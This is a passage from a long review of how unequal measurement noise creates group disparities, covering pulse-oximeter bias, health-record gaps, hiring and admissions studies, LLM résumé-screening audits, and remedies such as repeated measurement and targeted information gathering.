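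With the averages and standard deviations from the veterans' hospitals, the same subtraction cuts the gap in missed cases from about 10 points to about 2. Patwari and colleagues are right that correcting for the average cannot make detection equal when the spread differs, but it might remove most of the inequality in some hospitals.

A fixed correction has other weaknesses. In Patwari and colleagues' data, the difference in average error between Black and white patients was about 1.7 points at low and medium readings and 0.9 at high ones, so no single correction fits all readings. Race is also a poor stand-in for skin tone. If the device reads four points too high for half of a group and is right on average for the other half, subtracting the group's average error of two points leaves the first half two points too high and the second half two points too low. Patwari and colleagues suggest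 that some of the extra spread among Black patients arises because the category covers a wide range of skin tones. A correction based on measured skin tone could remove that part.

Mixed skin tones are unlikely to be the main reason for the larger spread of errors among Black patients in the surgical study. To raise the standard deviation from 6.3 to 9.1 on their own, they would have to make the average error vary from patient to patient with a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. In the studies that Al-Halawani and colleagues reviewed, the average error for Black participants as a whole was between 0.6 and 5.1 points, so differences that large between skin tones seem implausible.

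Doctors could also draw blood once, note how far off the oximeter was, and correct that patient's later readings by the same amount. Valbuena and colleagues looked at patients with two pairs of oximeter and blood readings on the same day. Among white patients whose first oximeter reading had been accurate or too low, a later reading of 92% missed low oxygen 2.7% of the time. For Black patients the figure was 12.9%, which would make one accurate reading a weaker sign that later ones can be trusted. But the confidence interval runs from below zero to 29%, so the difference could easily be chance.

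### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long judged oximeters mainly by their overall root mean square error, which Valbuena and colleagues report must be no more than 2 to 3 points. It is the square root of the squared average error plus the squared standard deviation of the errors, so it includes both bias and noise. But it can conceal differences between groups. According to Parr and colleagues, the FDA recommended that at least two participants or 15% of them, whichever is more, have dark skin. If the root mean square error is 5 points for that 15% and 2 points for everyone else, the overall figure is about 2.7, and the device can pass.

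In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter testing in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft marked non-binding and not for implementation. Healio (2025) reports that the draft recommends assessing participants' skin tone both by eye, for example with the Monk Skin Tone Scale, and by an objective measurement. Manufacturers whose devices perform comparably across skin tones would say so on the label. The FDA expects some existing devices to qualify without major changes and intends to review their new labels within 30 days.

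The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit. As of late 2026, US manufacturers face a general limit on error and a proposal about skin tone, but no binding requirement to show equal performance.

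Some companies are promoting better devices. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an error of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones. That is well within the limit, but it is a single figure for everyone, so the error could still differ between groups.

### From misreadings to treatment and survival

The blood comparisons show that the sensor misses low oxygen more often in some patients. It is harder to establish whether this changes their treatment, because clinicians also see the patient's breathing, other vital signs and laboratory results.

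Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, examined the decision to put intensive care patients on a ventilator. They estimated how treatment would differ if Black patients kept their other characteristics but had the oxygen measurements of comparable white patients. In two US datasets, differences in oxygen measurements lowered Black patients' rate of ventilation by only 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points. They had a larger effect on the duration of ventilation, adding 2.3 hours in one dataset and 7.4 in the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinicians deciding whether to ventilate may use other information to make up for misleading readings.

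The estimates depend on causal assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The oxygen measurements in the analysis also include the true level from the blood test, so the effects may partly reflect real differences in patients' oxygen. In addition, the study is about clinicians, not algorithms. An algorithm trained on oximeter readings and other vital signs might or might not learn to compensate in the same way, and none of these oximeter studies tests such an algorithm.

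Sensor errors may affect treatment more when the eligibility rule is clearer. Parr and colleagues describe a study of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in which the odds that oximeter readings would miss a need for treatment were 46% higher for Black patients than for white patients. Patients whose need went unrecognized were about 10% less likely to receive treatment at any given time, and their odds of returning to the hospital within 30 days were more than twice as high. They were not significantly more likely to die in the hospital.

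Hidden low oxygen during surgery is more closely linked to death. Among the 25,234 patients in *Association of intraoperative occult hypoxemia*, those with at least one hidden episode had almost three times the odds of dying within 30 days. The link did not differ significantly by race, but a group that has hidden episodes more often would still suffer more harm overall. The link may partly reflect how sick patients were, because very sick patients may be both harder to measure and more likely to die, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove this effect. Parr and colleagues judged the evidence on unequal outcomes insufficient for firm conclusions.

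### Health records and access to care

Hospitals also predict illness from electronic health records, which contain only what clinicians have seen and written down. Clinicians have fewer chances to record the health of people who cannot afford care or who delay it. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) tested the consequences in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, using data from All of Us, a US research program that links volunteers' health records to surveys. Among 134,513 participants, 43% reported trouble affording care in the previous year and 35% had delayed it. Black and Hispanic participants were more likely to be in these groups.

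Zink and colleagues checked how often health records lacked a condition that a participant reported having. For 29 of the 37 conditions they examined, the diagnosis was missing significantly more often for participants with delayed or unaffordable care than for other participants. Records lacked 47% of the first group's reported cases of high blood pressure, compared with 41% for other participants, and 64% of their reported cases of depression, compared with 60%.

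These gaps are small next to the amount missing for everyone. Some of the missing diagnoses may be in the files of clinics outside the program, and some self-reports are surely wrong. People with poorer access lacked 2.0 diagnoses on average, compared with 1.7 for other people, but those with poorer access also reported more illness, so there was more to miss. After adjusting for the conditions people reported, Zink and colleagues found that poor access lowered the chance of a matching record by only about one percentage point, or two if they searched just the previous year's records.

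A missing diagnosis always makes a person look healthier, while random noise can make them look healthier or sicker. Incomplete records therefore contain measurement bias as well as noise, and a model that uses them will tend to underestimate the risk of people who see doctors less.

The results for diabetes fit this description. Zink and colleagues trained a model on the records of 52,046 people without a diabetes diagnosis to predict who would be diagnosed within two years. It identified 66.4% of the new cases among people with ordinary access to care, 58.2% among those who had trouble affording care and 57.0% among those who had delayed it. False alarms were slightly less common in the last two groups. The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, so the model may rank people about equally well within each group but score people with poorer access too low for the shared threshold.

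The published confidence intervals for these detection rates, about 0.7 points either way, are far too narrow. Only 0.6% of the sample, or roughly 310 people, developed diabetes. Even if all of them had belonged to one group, chance alone could move that group's detection rate by more than 5 points in either direction. The gap of 8 or 9 points is plausible but less certain than those intervals suggest.

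When Zink and colleagues added self-reported conditions to the model's inputs, detection rose from 58.2% to 69.4% among people who had trouble affording care, and the gaps mostly closed. This supports the idea that missing information caused the gaps, although the AUC again did not change significantly. Adding only an indicator of whether a person had ordinary access to care helped much less.

The model was trained for research, so the study shows how incomplete records can affect predictions but not how those predictions affected patients. The outcome it predicts also comes from the records, so someone who develops diabetes but cannot afford to see a doctor counts as healthy, and a prediction that they would stay well counts as correct. If such cases are common, the model misses more people with poor access to care than the study's figures indicate. Zink and colleagues could not check how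 common they are.

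## Field experiments and policy changes: hiring and college admissions

Extra information closed most of the gaps in Zink and colleagues' diabetes model. Employers and colleges also gain or lose signals about applicants, for example when they adopt a test or when a law forbids a question. If unequal noise causes a disparity, a new signal that is equally accurate for everyone should shrink it.

Suppose the employer in the running example hires everyone whose estimate exceeds 1 after an interview, and then adds a test with a noise variance of 1 in both groups. Reliability rises from 0.8 to 0.83 in the better-measured group and from 0.5 to 0.67 in the noisier one. If the groups are equal in size and the number of jobs stays the same, the noisier group's share of hires rises from 37% to 44%. The average quality of its hires also improves more, by 0.14 compared with 0.08. An employer who underestimates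 a group will also hire more of its members after seeing better evidence, so a rise in hiring alone is not enough to tell whether the problem was noisy measurement or a mistaken belief.

### Job tests, drug tests and criminal records

Between June 1999 and the middle of 2000, a US retail chain replaced its paper application forms with electronic ones that included a 100-question personality test. The 1,363 stores made the change at different times, so *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) could compare stores that had the test with stores that did not yet have it. The sample contains 33,924 hires, of whom 8,363 took the test. The paper measures productivity by how long workers stayed, typically about three months.

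Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on the test on average, and Hispanic applicants scored 0.12 below. The test had no measurable effect on the racial mix of hires, even though managers hired almost nobody from the lowest-scoring quarter. Workers hired with the test stayed 10% to 12% longer, and the increase was about the same for minority and white workers.

Autor and Scarborough explain this with a model in which the groups differ in average productivity and managers already know it. Managers therefore learn little about the groups from an unbiased test but a lot about individuals, so they choose better people from each group in roughly the same proportions as before. The model assumes that interviews and tests are equally noisy for everyone, an assumption they defend with earlier research on employment tests.

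The study was not designed to detect unequal noise, but its results are evidence against a large difference in noise at this chain. If interviews had been much noisier for minority applicants but the test had not, then after the test was introduced, minority hiring should have risen and minority hires should have improved the most. Neither happened. This conclusion is tentative because the chain did not keep its old paper applications, so nobody can check whether the mix of applicants changed. The electronic system also warned managers about criminal records, so the test was not the only new signal.

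Drug testing had a clearer effect on who got hired. Some US states passed laws that encouraged employers to test for drugs, while others restricted testing or did little. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, used differences in the timing and content of these laws to estimate the effect of testing. Laws that encouraged testing raised Black employment by 7% to 30% in industries that commonly test, and raised Black workers' relative wages there by 1.4% to 13%. Low-skilled Black men gained most. Without testing, employers seem to have hired white women in their place. According to Mic's *New Study Finds Unlikely Beneficiaries of Drug Testing*, Black men's overall employment rate did not change, because they moved from worse jobs into better ones.

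A mistaken prior explains these results well. Chicago Policy Review's *The Results Are In* (2013) cites a national survey in which 12% of Black and 13% of white respondents reported using drugs, although hiring managers believed that Black applicants were more likely to use them. A negative test would correct that belief about the applicant who took it.

Unequal noise does not easily explain them. Suppose employers know that about 12% of each group uses drugs but have less accurate information about individual Black applicants. Their estimates for Black applicants would all be close to 12%. An employer willing to accept a 20% risk would hire nearly all of them, and a drug test would then reduce Black hiring. Noise could produce Wozniak's result only if employers required a risk below 12%, so that applicants had to look safer than average to be hired.

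"Ban the box" laws remove a signal by forbidding employers to ask about criminal records on application forms. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a criminal record and whether his name was distinctively Black or white. At companies that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterward.

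This also looks like an effect of priors. Removing the question makes the application less informative about everyone, and if employers thought that both groups had the same conviction rate, they would have no reason to start treating them differently. Black men have convictions more often, so even an accurate prior would produce some gap. Agan and Starr think the gap is too large for an accurate prior to explain and that employers exaggerate the real difference. Black men without records lose out because they can no longer show that they have none. In a research brief based on the experiment, Agan and Starr call the policy a counterproductive way to reduce racial disparities in employment.

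Studies of actual employment disagree about the overall effect of ban-the-box laws. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* describes two of them. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that the laws help low-skilled Black workers and probably harm women, while Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees became less likely to have jobs. An experiment with fictitious applicants cannot settle this, because it measures only callbacks and does not count the people with records who now get interviews. It provides stronger evidence about how employers respond to missing information than about the policy as a whole.

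### Where discrimination occurs in a large résumé audit

A newer experiment deals more directly with unequal noise. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements across the United States in 2016 and 2017. Each advertisement received four résumés with randomly chosen names and qualifications. They then matched each job to official data on its tasks.

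About 15% of the applications led to a callback. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men than for otherwise identical white men. This gap depended heavily on the job, from 5.1 points in management to 1.7 points in office and administrative support. White women, Black women and Hispanic men also faced significant gaps in management, but Hispanic women did not.

The type of task seems to matter more than the job title. Braun and colleagues sorted the jobs into four clusters by task, two of which were highly analytical. In the analytical cluster with little routine work, the callback gap for Black men was 3.6 percentage points, or 42% of the callback rate for white men. In the analytical cluster with more routine work, no group faced a significant gap. The clusters are somewhat arbitrary because the sorting method gave different groupings from different starting points, though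 the main pattern remained.

The explanation that Braun and colleagues propose is that employers judge applicants in two ways. One is objective, such as checking a certificate, and is equally accurate for everyone. The other is a subjective impression of the résumé, which has noise variance B for white men and B/π for another group, where π is less than 1. An employer gives the subjective impression a weight E and the objective check a weight 1 − E, so the other group's combined assessment has extra noise variance of

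E² × B × (1/π − 1)

Doubling E, the reliance on impressions, quadruples the extra variance. If B is 1 and π is 0.5, for example, raising E from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the extra variance from 0.09 to 0.36. E is low for routine jobs because employers can check the relevant skills, and higher for jobs that require leadership or creativity, which are hard to verify from a résumé.

The model depends on an assumption about how employers choose E. A fully Bayesian employer would give less weight to less accurate impressions. If impressions were poor for everybody, this employer would largely ignore them, and the difference in accuracy between groups would hardly matter. In the example, raising B from 1 to 4 cuts the difference in precision (one divided by the noise variance) from 0.5 to 0.125. With fully Bayesian employers, the prediction about management jobs would therefore weaken or even reverse.

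Braun and colleagues therefore assume that employers set the weight according to what the job requires. A firm that wants a leader looks for signs of leadership, even if those signs are unreliable. Braun and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that employers do not fully adjust for the quality of their signals. In that study, managers who overrode a job test's recommendations hired people who left sooner.

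The model works only if employers discount the combined assessment because it is noisy but do not rebalance its two parts. If they instead ranked applicants by unadjusted assessments and called back the top 15%, the noisier group would get more callbacks, as in the work of Emelianov and colleagues. Some employers may behave as the model requires, but the experiment does not measure how they weigh information about applicants.

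The data support the half of the theory that does not need this assumption. Callback gaps were smaller in jobs with more routine tasks, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. A Bayesian employer would also discriminate less where objective checks are better. The separate effect of analytical and interpersonal tasks was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Even the combined pattern is uncertain, because a few common occupations supply most of the variation. The researchers estimate that the 175 occupations provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and a test that allows for this gives a p-value of 0.15. The p-value falls to 0.036 when they control for each occupation's pay and education level.

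Braun and colleagues put more weight on the qualifications that they assigned at random. Two of these, an internship in sales and a combination of programming and data skills, raised callbacks by about one point on average. Each narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about four points in jobs that rely more on objective checks, but not in jobs that rely more on impressions. The gap in jobs with more objective checks was only about two points to begin with, so the estimates imply that it reversed. The model rules out such a reversal, and the result may be due to chance. After a correction for testing six qualifications, only the internship result remained significant.

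These results are consistent with unequal noise, but also with a low prior that strong evidence can overcome. Braun and colleagues do not try to separate prejudice from poor information within a job. To do that, they would need to measure the applicants' job performance, which is impossible because the applicants are fictitious.

### What name-swapping tests of language models measure

Many employers now use artificial intelligence to read résumés first, and researchers have adapted the same kind of experiment to language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black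 names. Models released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favored Black names by up to 3.01 points. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, audited four other models and found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with caste.

Such audits measure different treatment, meaning whether a model responds differently to the same document when the name changes. They do not detect unequal noise, which is a difference between groups in how accurately the document reflects the person. The group-blind employer in the opening example would pass the audit, because swapping a man's name for a woman's never changes its decision, but its test would still miss twice as many qualified women as qualified men.

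A gap in a name-swapping audit doesn't establish that noise is unequal either. The group-aware employer in the example would fail the audit because it correctly treats a woman's pass as weaker evidence, but an employer who dislikes or underrates women would also fail. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in training after 2023 reversed the gap in language models. It is unlikely that real applicants' résumés switched from being more informative for one group to being more informative for the other in the same period.

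In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) start with a résumé that meets a job's requirements, then add desirable qualifications or remove required ones, so they know which version is better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, but many models scored below 95%. Models also often chose between two equally qualified candidates when they could have abstained. By assigning the better and worse résumés to candidates from different groups, the researchers can check whether a model misreads one group's résumés more often.

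That test would detect noise the model adds while reading but not noise already in the résumé, because the researchers define the better candidate by what the résumé contains. If able people from one group have fewer chances to get internships, or describe their work in ways that reveal less, a model could read every word correctly and still predict their ability less accurately. Detecting this requires real résumés linked to later performance, and some way to learn about the applicants who were turned down. Blattner and Nelson could use rejected borrowers' other debts as a substitute for the missing outcomes, but nobody has an equally good substitute for rejected job applicants.

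### When dropping an admissions test helps

Requiring a test affects both who applies to a college and what the college knows about them. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) extends Phelps's model to cover both effects. Quality again has the same distribution in two groups, but the college sees several noisy features, such as grades, letters and a test score. It weights these by how accurate they are for each group and admits the applicants with the highest estimated quality. It has places for fewer than half. Only some members of each group can take the test, perhaps because of its cost or location, and the rest cannot apply to a college that requires it.

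If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average quality of the students admitted from each group, because the college knows less. It also reduces the chances of the ablest applicants in both groups. The effect on the noisier group's share of places depends on what the remaining features contain. Write ρ for the reliability of all the features combined. The noisier group's share rises exactly when

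(ρ_measured / ρ_noisier, without the test) < (ρ_measured / ρ_noisier, with the test)

Dropping the test helps the noisier group if doing so makes the college's information about the two groups more equal. This can happen if the test is much noisier for that group than the other features are. But if the other features are more accurate for privileged applicants because the college knows their schools and teachers, the test is most valuable for everyone else, and dropping it hurts them.

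Barriers to taking the test can reverse that conclusion. Garg and colleagues prove that, with everything else held fixed, there is a critical level of access below which dropping the test increases the noisier group's share of places. There is a separate critical level of access for the quality of the students admitted from each group.

In the running example, grades and letters have a noise variance of 0.25 in one group and 1 in the other, while the test has a noise variance of 1 in both. The groups are equal in size, everyone in the better-measured group can take the test, and the college has places for 10% of all students.

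| Policy | Noisier group's share of places | Average quality of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 44% | 1.52 |
| Test required, 60% of the noisier group can take it | 33% | 1.45 |
| Test required, 40% of the noisier group can take it | 25% | 1.40 |
| No test | 37% | 1.42 |

With full access to the test, dropping it lowers both the noisier group's share of places and average quality. With 40% access, dropping it raises both. With 60% access, the college has to choose, because dropping the test raises the group's share but lowers average quality. Dropping the test raises the group's share only when access is below about 74%.

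Real test access may fall in the range where the choice is hard. Garg and colleagues cite a study by Joshua Hyman, who found that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would score that well but take neither test. That puts access among capable poor students at about two-thirds. But the critical levels in the example depend on invented noise figures, so a college would have to estimate its own.

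### Students who choose whether to take the test

In a second version of the model, each student knows their own grades and other features and takes the test only if the chance of admission justifies the cost. Garg and colleagues prove that when there is one college, students whose other features put them above a certain level take the test and the rest do not. Most of those who skip it would have been rejected anyway, so a given fall in the number of test-takers does much less harm than it would if access were random.

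A second college complicates this. Suppose the college that everyone prefers requires the test and the other does not. Students who are sure of a place at the second college may not bother to take the test, while weaker students, who lack that guarantee, take it. The preferred college can then end up with weaker students than its rival. In one simulation with a costly test, both colleges dropped the requirement, although the preferred one would have had better students if both had kept it.

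Garg and colleagues also ran simulations based on students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They treated college grades after the first year as true quality and divided the students by the economic privilege of their high schools. They then estimated the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, in grade points.

| Feature | More privileged high schools | Less privileged high schools |
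|---|---|---|
| High school class rank | 2.00 | 2.65 |
| Test score | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| First-year college grades | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Class rank is noisier for students from less privileged schools, while the test is slightly less noisy for them. The test is noisier than class rank in both groups, so it is useful mainly as an addition to class rank.

The simulated college has 10,000 applicants, half from each group, and 1,000 places. Everyone in the more privileged group takes the test, compared with 40% of the other group. Garg and colleagues chose that figure because Californian students from the poorest two-fifths of families are 38% as likely to take the SAT as those from the richest two-fifths.

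| Other feature available | Who takes the test | Average grades, with test | Average grades, without test | Less privileged share, with test | Less privileged share, without test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Students who choose to | 3.42 | 3.33 | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| Class rank | A random 40% | 3.38 | 3.33 | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| First-year college grades | Students who choose to | 3.76 | 3.74 | 52.5% | 52.4% |
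| First-year college grades | A random 40% | 3.66 | 3.74 | 29.4% | 52.4% |

If students choose well, dropping the test lowers both the less privileged share and average grades, though hardly at all when the college has first-year grades. If access is random, dropping it raises the less privileged share by 12 points with class rank and 23 with first-year grades, while average grades fall with class rank and rise with first-year grades. First-year grades are a far better signal than any college has for ordinary applicants, so the class-rank rows are closer to a real admissions decision. In those rows, whether the requirement helps or hurts the less privileged group depends on why students skip the test.

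Garg and colleagues stress that their simulations illustrate the theory and do not forecast what would happen in Texas. Nearly all the students in the data had taken a test, so the researchers had to invent the barriers to testing. The data also covered only enrolled students, whom the university had selected partly by the same features. College grades depend partly on luck and on the subject studied, so treating them as true quality makes every feature look noisier than it is.

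### What colleges found

In 2020, a University of California faculty task force concluded, in a passage that Garg and colleagues quote, that test scores predicted college results better for students from underrepresented groups and so let campuses choose among them more precisely. This is the opposite of the older SAT finding that Aigner and Cain relied on. The test, the students and the rest of the application have all changed since the 1970s, so a college cannot assume that scores are still noisier for the same groups.

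The university dropped the tests anyway, first suspending the requirement and then agreeing, in a 2021 legal settlement, to ignore SAT and ACT scores entirely in admissions and scholarships. A test can be informative about the people who take it and still keep others from applying, so the task force's finding did not refute the critics' argument about access. After Berkeley stopped requiring the GRE, the equivalent test for graduate school, applications rose by 19% overall and by 42% among underrepresented applicants for doctorates. The pandemic may account for part of this increase, and more applications do not necessarily mean more admissions.

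The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) restored its testing requirement in 2022 after suspending it during the pandemic. It said that scores helped it assess all applicants and identify well-prepared students whose schools offered no advanced courses. This fits the case for testing in the model, where a test adds the most information about applicants whose other features are least informative. MIT also teaches demanding mathematics to every student, so its experience may not apply to other colleges.

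Later studies of highly selective colleges mostly support MIT's view. John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine reported in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (2024) that students who scored a perfect 1600 on the SAT earned first-year grades 0.43 points higher than similar students who scored 1200. High school grades were a much weaker predictor. Selection partly explains this contrast, because nearly everyone at these colleges had excellent high school grades, which leaves little variation to predict from.

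Sacerdote, Tine and Douglas Staiger then examined one elite college in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds* (2025). SAT scores predicted first-year grades equally well across income groups, which is evidence against unequal noise in the test itself. When the college let applicants decide whether to submit a score, many disadvantaged applicants withheld scores that would have helped them. The researchers estimate that submitting would have raised the admission chances of high-achieving disadvantaged applicants from 2.9% to 10.2%. These applicants misjudged their chances, so Garg and colleagues' simulations, in which students judge theirs correctly, may make a test requirement look better than it would be in practice.

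Evidence from less selective colleges is more favorable to dropping tests. Christopher Bennett's *Untested Admissions* (2022) followed nearly 100 private colleges that made scores optional between 2005 and 2016. The number of new students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups rose by 10% to 12% relative to similar colleges, and the number receiving federal grants for low-income students rose by 3% to 4%. By contrast, a study by Emilio Borghesan, cited by Garg and colleagues, estimated that banning the SAT altogether would slightly increase the number of low-income students and have a negligible effect on underrepresented minorities. Critics also cite Jesse Rothstein's finding that the SAT adds little to predictions once researchers account for students' backgrounds and how colleges select them.

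The University of California's results since the change are hard to interpret. In November 2025, a working group at its San Diego campus reported that the number of entering students with math skills below high school level had grown nearly thirtyfold in five years, although many of them had good grades in math. The group blamed the loss of test scores, the pandemic, grade inflation and the campus's decision to admit more students from poorly resourced high schools. Uneven grade inflation across schools makes grades a worse signal of preparation, which would make a test more useful than when the task force studied it. The San Diego figures are not enough to separate that effect from the others, and they omit the able students who applied only because they no longer needed a score.

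## Remedies: gathering more data on the noisier group

Another remedy is to gather more information, chiefly about the noisier group. This is the opposite of dropping an admissions test, which removes information about everyone. The new data needs to include more facts about each person, because adding records of more people does not reduce measurement noise.

Collecting records of more people reduces what Chen and colleagues call variance, and it tends to let random errors in the outcome labels cancel out. But if the employer in the opening example tested another 10,000 women, the next woman's pass would still be equally weak evidence about her. To reduce the noise, the employer has to learn more about each woman, through a better test, a repeat of the same test or a different kind of evidence. Records of more people can help indirectly, by showing which new features are worth collecting.

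### Measuring the same person again

Averaging n measurements with independent errors divides the noise variance by n. In the running example, averaging four measurements of each person in the noisier group cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. The two groups then have the same distribution of estimates, so any threshold selects the same share of each group. At a threshold of 1, the noisier group's selection rate rises from 7.9% to 13.2%.

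Testing everyone four times also closes most of the gap. Reliability rises to 0.94 in the better-measured group, and 15.1% of that group and 13.2% of the noisier one pass the threshold. The better-measured group's relative advantage in selection rate falls from 67% to about 14%. The employer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

Repetition works much less well if the same error recurs each time. A second reading from the same oximeter passes through the same skin, and two credit scores may draw on the same thin file. Let c be the part of the noise variance that all of a person's measurements share, out of a total of 1. The average of n measurements then has a noise variance of

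c + (1 − c)/n

If half of the noise variance is shared across measurements, averaging four measurements reduces the variance from 1 to only 0.625, and more repeats cannot bring it below 0.5. If a tenth is shared, the employer needs six measurements instead of four to reach 0.25.

Shared errors also make a signal look more reliable than it is. Khani and Liang suggested estimating reliability by measuring people twice and correlating the results. If the two measurements share half of their noise, the correlation in the noisier group is 0.75, although the true reliability is 0.5. The decision-maker could wrongly conclude that the two groups are measured almost equally well.

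Adding a different kind of measurement avoids the problem. If a second test is as noisy as the first but its errors are unrelated to the first test's, averaging one result from each gives a noise variance of 0.5, the same as repeating the first test forever.

### Active fairness

Measuring a whole group four times may cost too much. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) proposed spending a limited budget on the groups or individuals that are harder to classify, to equalize error rates. They reject the usual alternative, randomizing some decisions in the group with fewer errors, as wasteful and unfair to the people the randomization harms.

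Both versions of their method start with a random forest trained on people whose features are all known. If a new person is missing a feature, the model follows both branches wherever a tree splits on that feature and averages the results, so it can predict from any subset of features.

In the group version, the developer ranks the features by importance and chooses how many to use for each group. The model might use the top 20 features for urban households and the top 60 for rural ones. The developer then adjusts these numbers and the decision threshold until the groups' error rates match.

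The individual version collects features one at a time:

1. The model predicts the person's probability of having the outcome from the features collected so far.
2. If the probability is below a lower limit or above an upper one, the model decides.
3. Otherwise it requests another feature and predicts again.
4. It stops when it reaches a limit, when no features remain, or when further features have stopped making it more confident.

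A system can choose the next feature to collect from a fixed ranking, or it can choose the one most likely to change that person's prediction. The second method collects little extra data on clear cases and automatically collects more on groups with more unclear cases.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets.

| Dataset | People or households | Features | Prediction | Groups compared |
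|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican household survey, 2016 | 70,305 | 183 | Poverty | Urban and rural, younger and older families |
| Adult | 49,000 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | White and non-white |
| German credit | 1,000 | 24 | Creditworthiness | Younger and older |
| Heart health | 906 | 17 | Heart condition | Younger and older |

Tests on the Mexican and Adult data kept the scores calibrated and equalized one error rate. With the same average number of features per person, group budgets produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than randomization in both groups. Equalizing both error rates together also worked on the Mexican, German and heart data. There, group and individual budgets both mostly outperformed randomization when the budget was small, and individual budgets tended to outperform group budgets.

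On the Adult dataset, no pair of budgets could equalize both error rates across the two groups, even when the model used every available feature. A developer in that position needs features that the dataset does not contain.

The advantage over randomization comes largely from the tight budget, because money saved by collecting fewer features about one group can be spent on features about the other. If the decision-maker could afford every feature for everyone, the noisier group could not gain from further data collection, and equal error rates would require collecting less about the better-measured group. That would save money, but like randomization it would make one group worse off without helping the other.

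The method also responds to any gap in error rates, whatever the cause. If the gap comes from different base rates, one group has to answer more questions even though its features are no noisier. In these experiments, every feature costs the same to collect, and supplying it places no burden on the person. Noriega-Campero and colleagues left it to later work to account for different prices and for the money, privacy and opportunities people lose by supplying data.

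### Selective information acquisition

*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) considers a lender with a different goal, which is to do as much good as possible with a fixed budget. The budget pays for both loans and closer checks on applicants, so each check leaves less money to lend.

In their example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400, and checking an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no formal history. Loans to half of them would be worth $1,000 each, and loans to the rest would be worth nothing. The lender can tell them apart only by checking, so without a check, a loan to one of the eight is worth $500 on average.

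Without checks, the lender gives all five loans to the applicants with full histories, for a total value of $3,750. If it instead checks all eight of the other applicants, it spends $400 and expects to find four good ones. The remaining $1,600 pays for their loans, which are worth $4,000. Checking therefore shifts all the lending from the applicants with full histories to the other group. If a check cost more than about $67, lending to the five applicants with full histories would again be the better use of the money.

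With more varied applicants, the lender needs an algorithm to choose whom to check:

1. Set a threshold for the estimated value of a loan, above which applicants receive one.
2. For each applicant, calculate the chance of exceeding the threshold after a check, and the average value of the loan if that happens.
3. Find the set of checks that produces the most value within the budget. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.
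4. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the best combination.

The lender needs to know in advance how much a check tends to reveal, which it can learn by checking a small random sample. The algorithm keeps spending within the budget only on average. In the example, six of the eight applicants might turn out to be good, but the money would run out after four loans. A lender that wants to guarantee a particular group some benefit can set a minimum value for that group, and the algorithm may then use a different threshold for each group.

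Cai and colleagues tested the algorithm on the German credit data. Their target group was the 28% of people who did not own their home. Of these, 60% were creditworthy, compared with 74% of homeowners. They assumed the lender had full predictions for owners but knew only the 60% average for non-owners unless it paid $100 for a check. A repaid loan was worth $1,000, a default cost $200, and the lender had $150,000 to spend on loans of $1,000.

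When the lender had to produce $50,000 of value for non-owners, checks raised the total value by 17%, from $102,000 to $119,000. Without checks, an average loan to a non-owner was worth $520, so the lender had to make about 96 loans without knowing which non-owners were good risks. Those loans took up nearly two-thirds of the budget. With checks, the lender could reach the $50,000 with fewer and better loans.

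The 17% is weak evidence of what a real lender would gain, because Cai and colleagues created the information gap by hiding features in the dataset and chose the prices themselves. They also fitted their prediction model to the same 1,000 people who then received the simulated lending decisions, which probably makes the checks look more informative than they would be for new applicants. In simulations with 500 invented applicants, checks helped most when they were cheap or revealed a lot, and when the lender had to produce more value for the target group.

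### Equal errors or the most benefit

Cai and colleagues reject active fairness's aim of equalizing error rates, citing earlier findings that doing so can harm the group it is meant to protect. They prefer to guarantee each group a minimum benefit.

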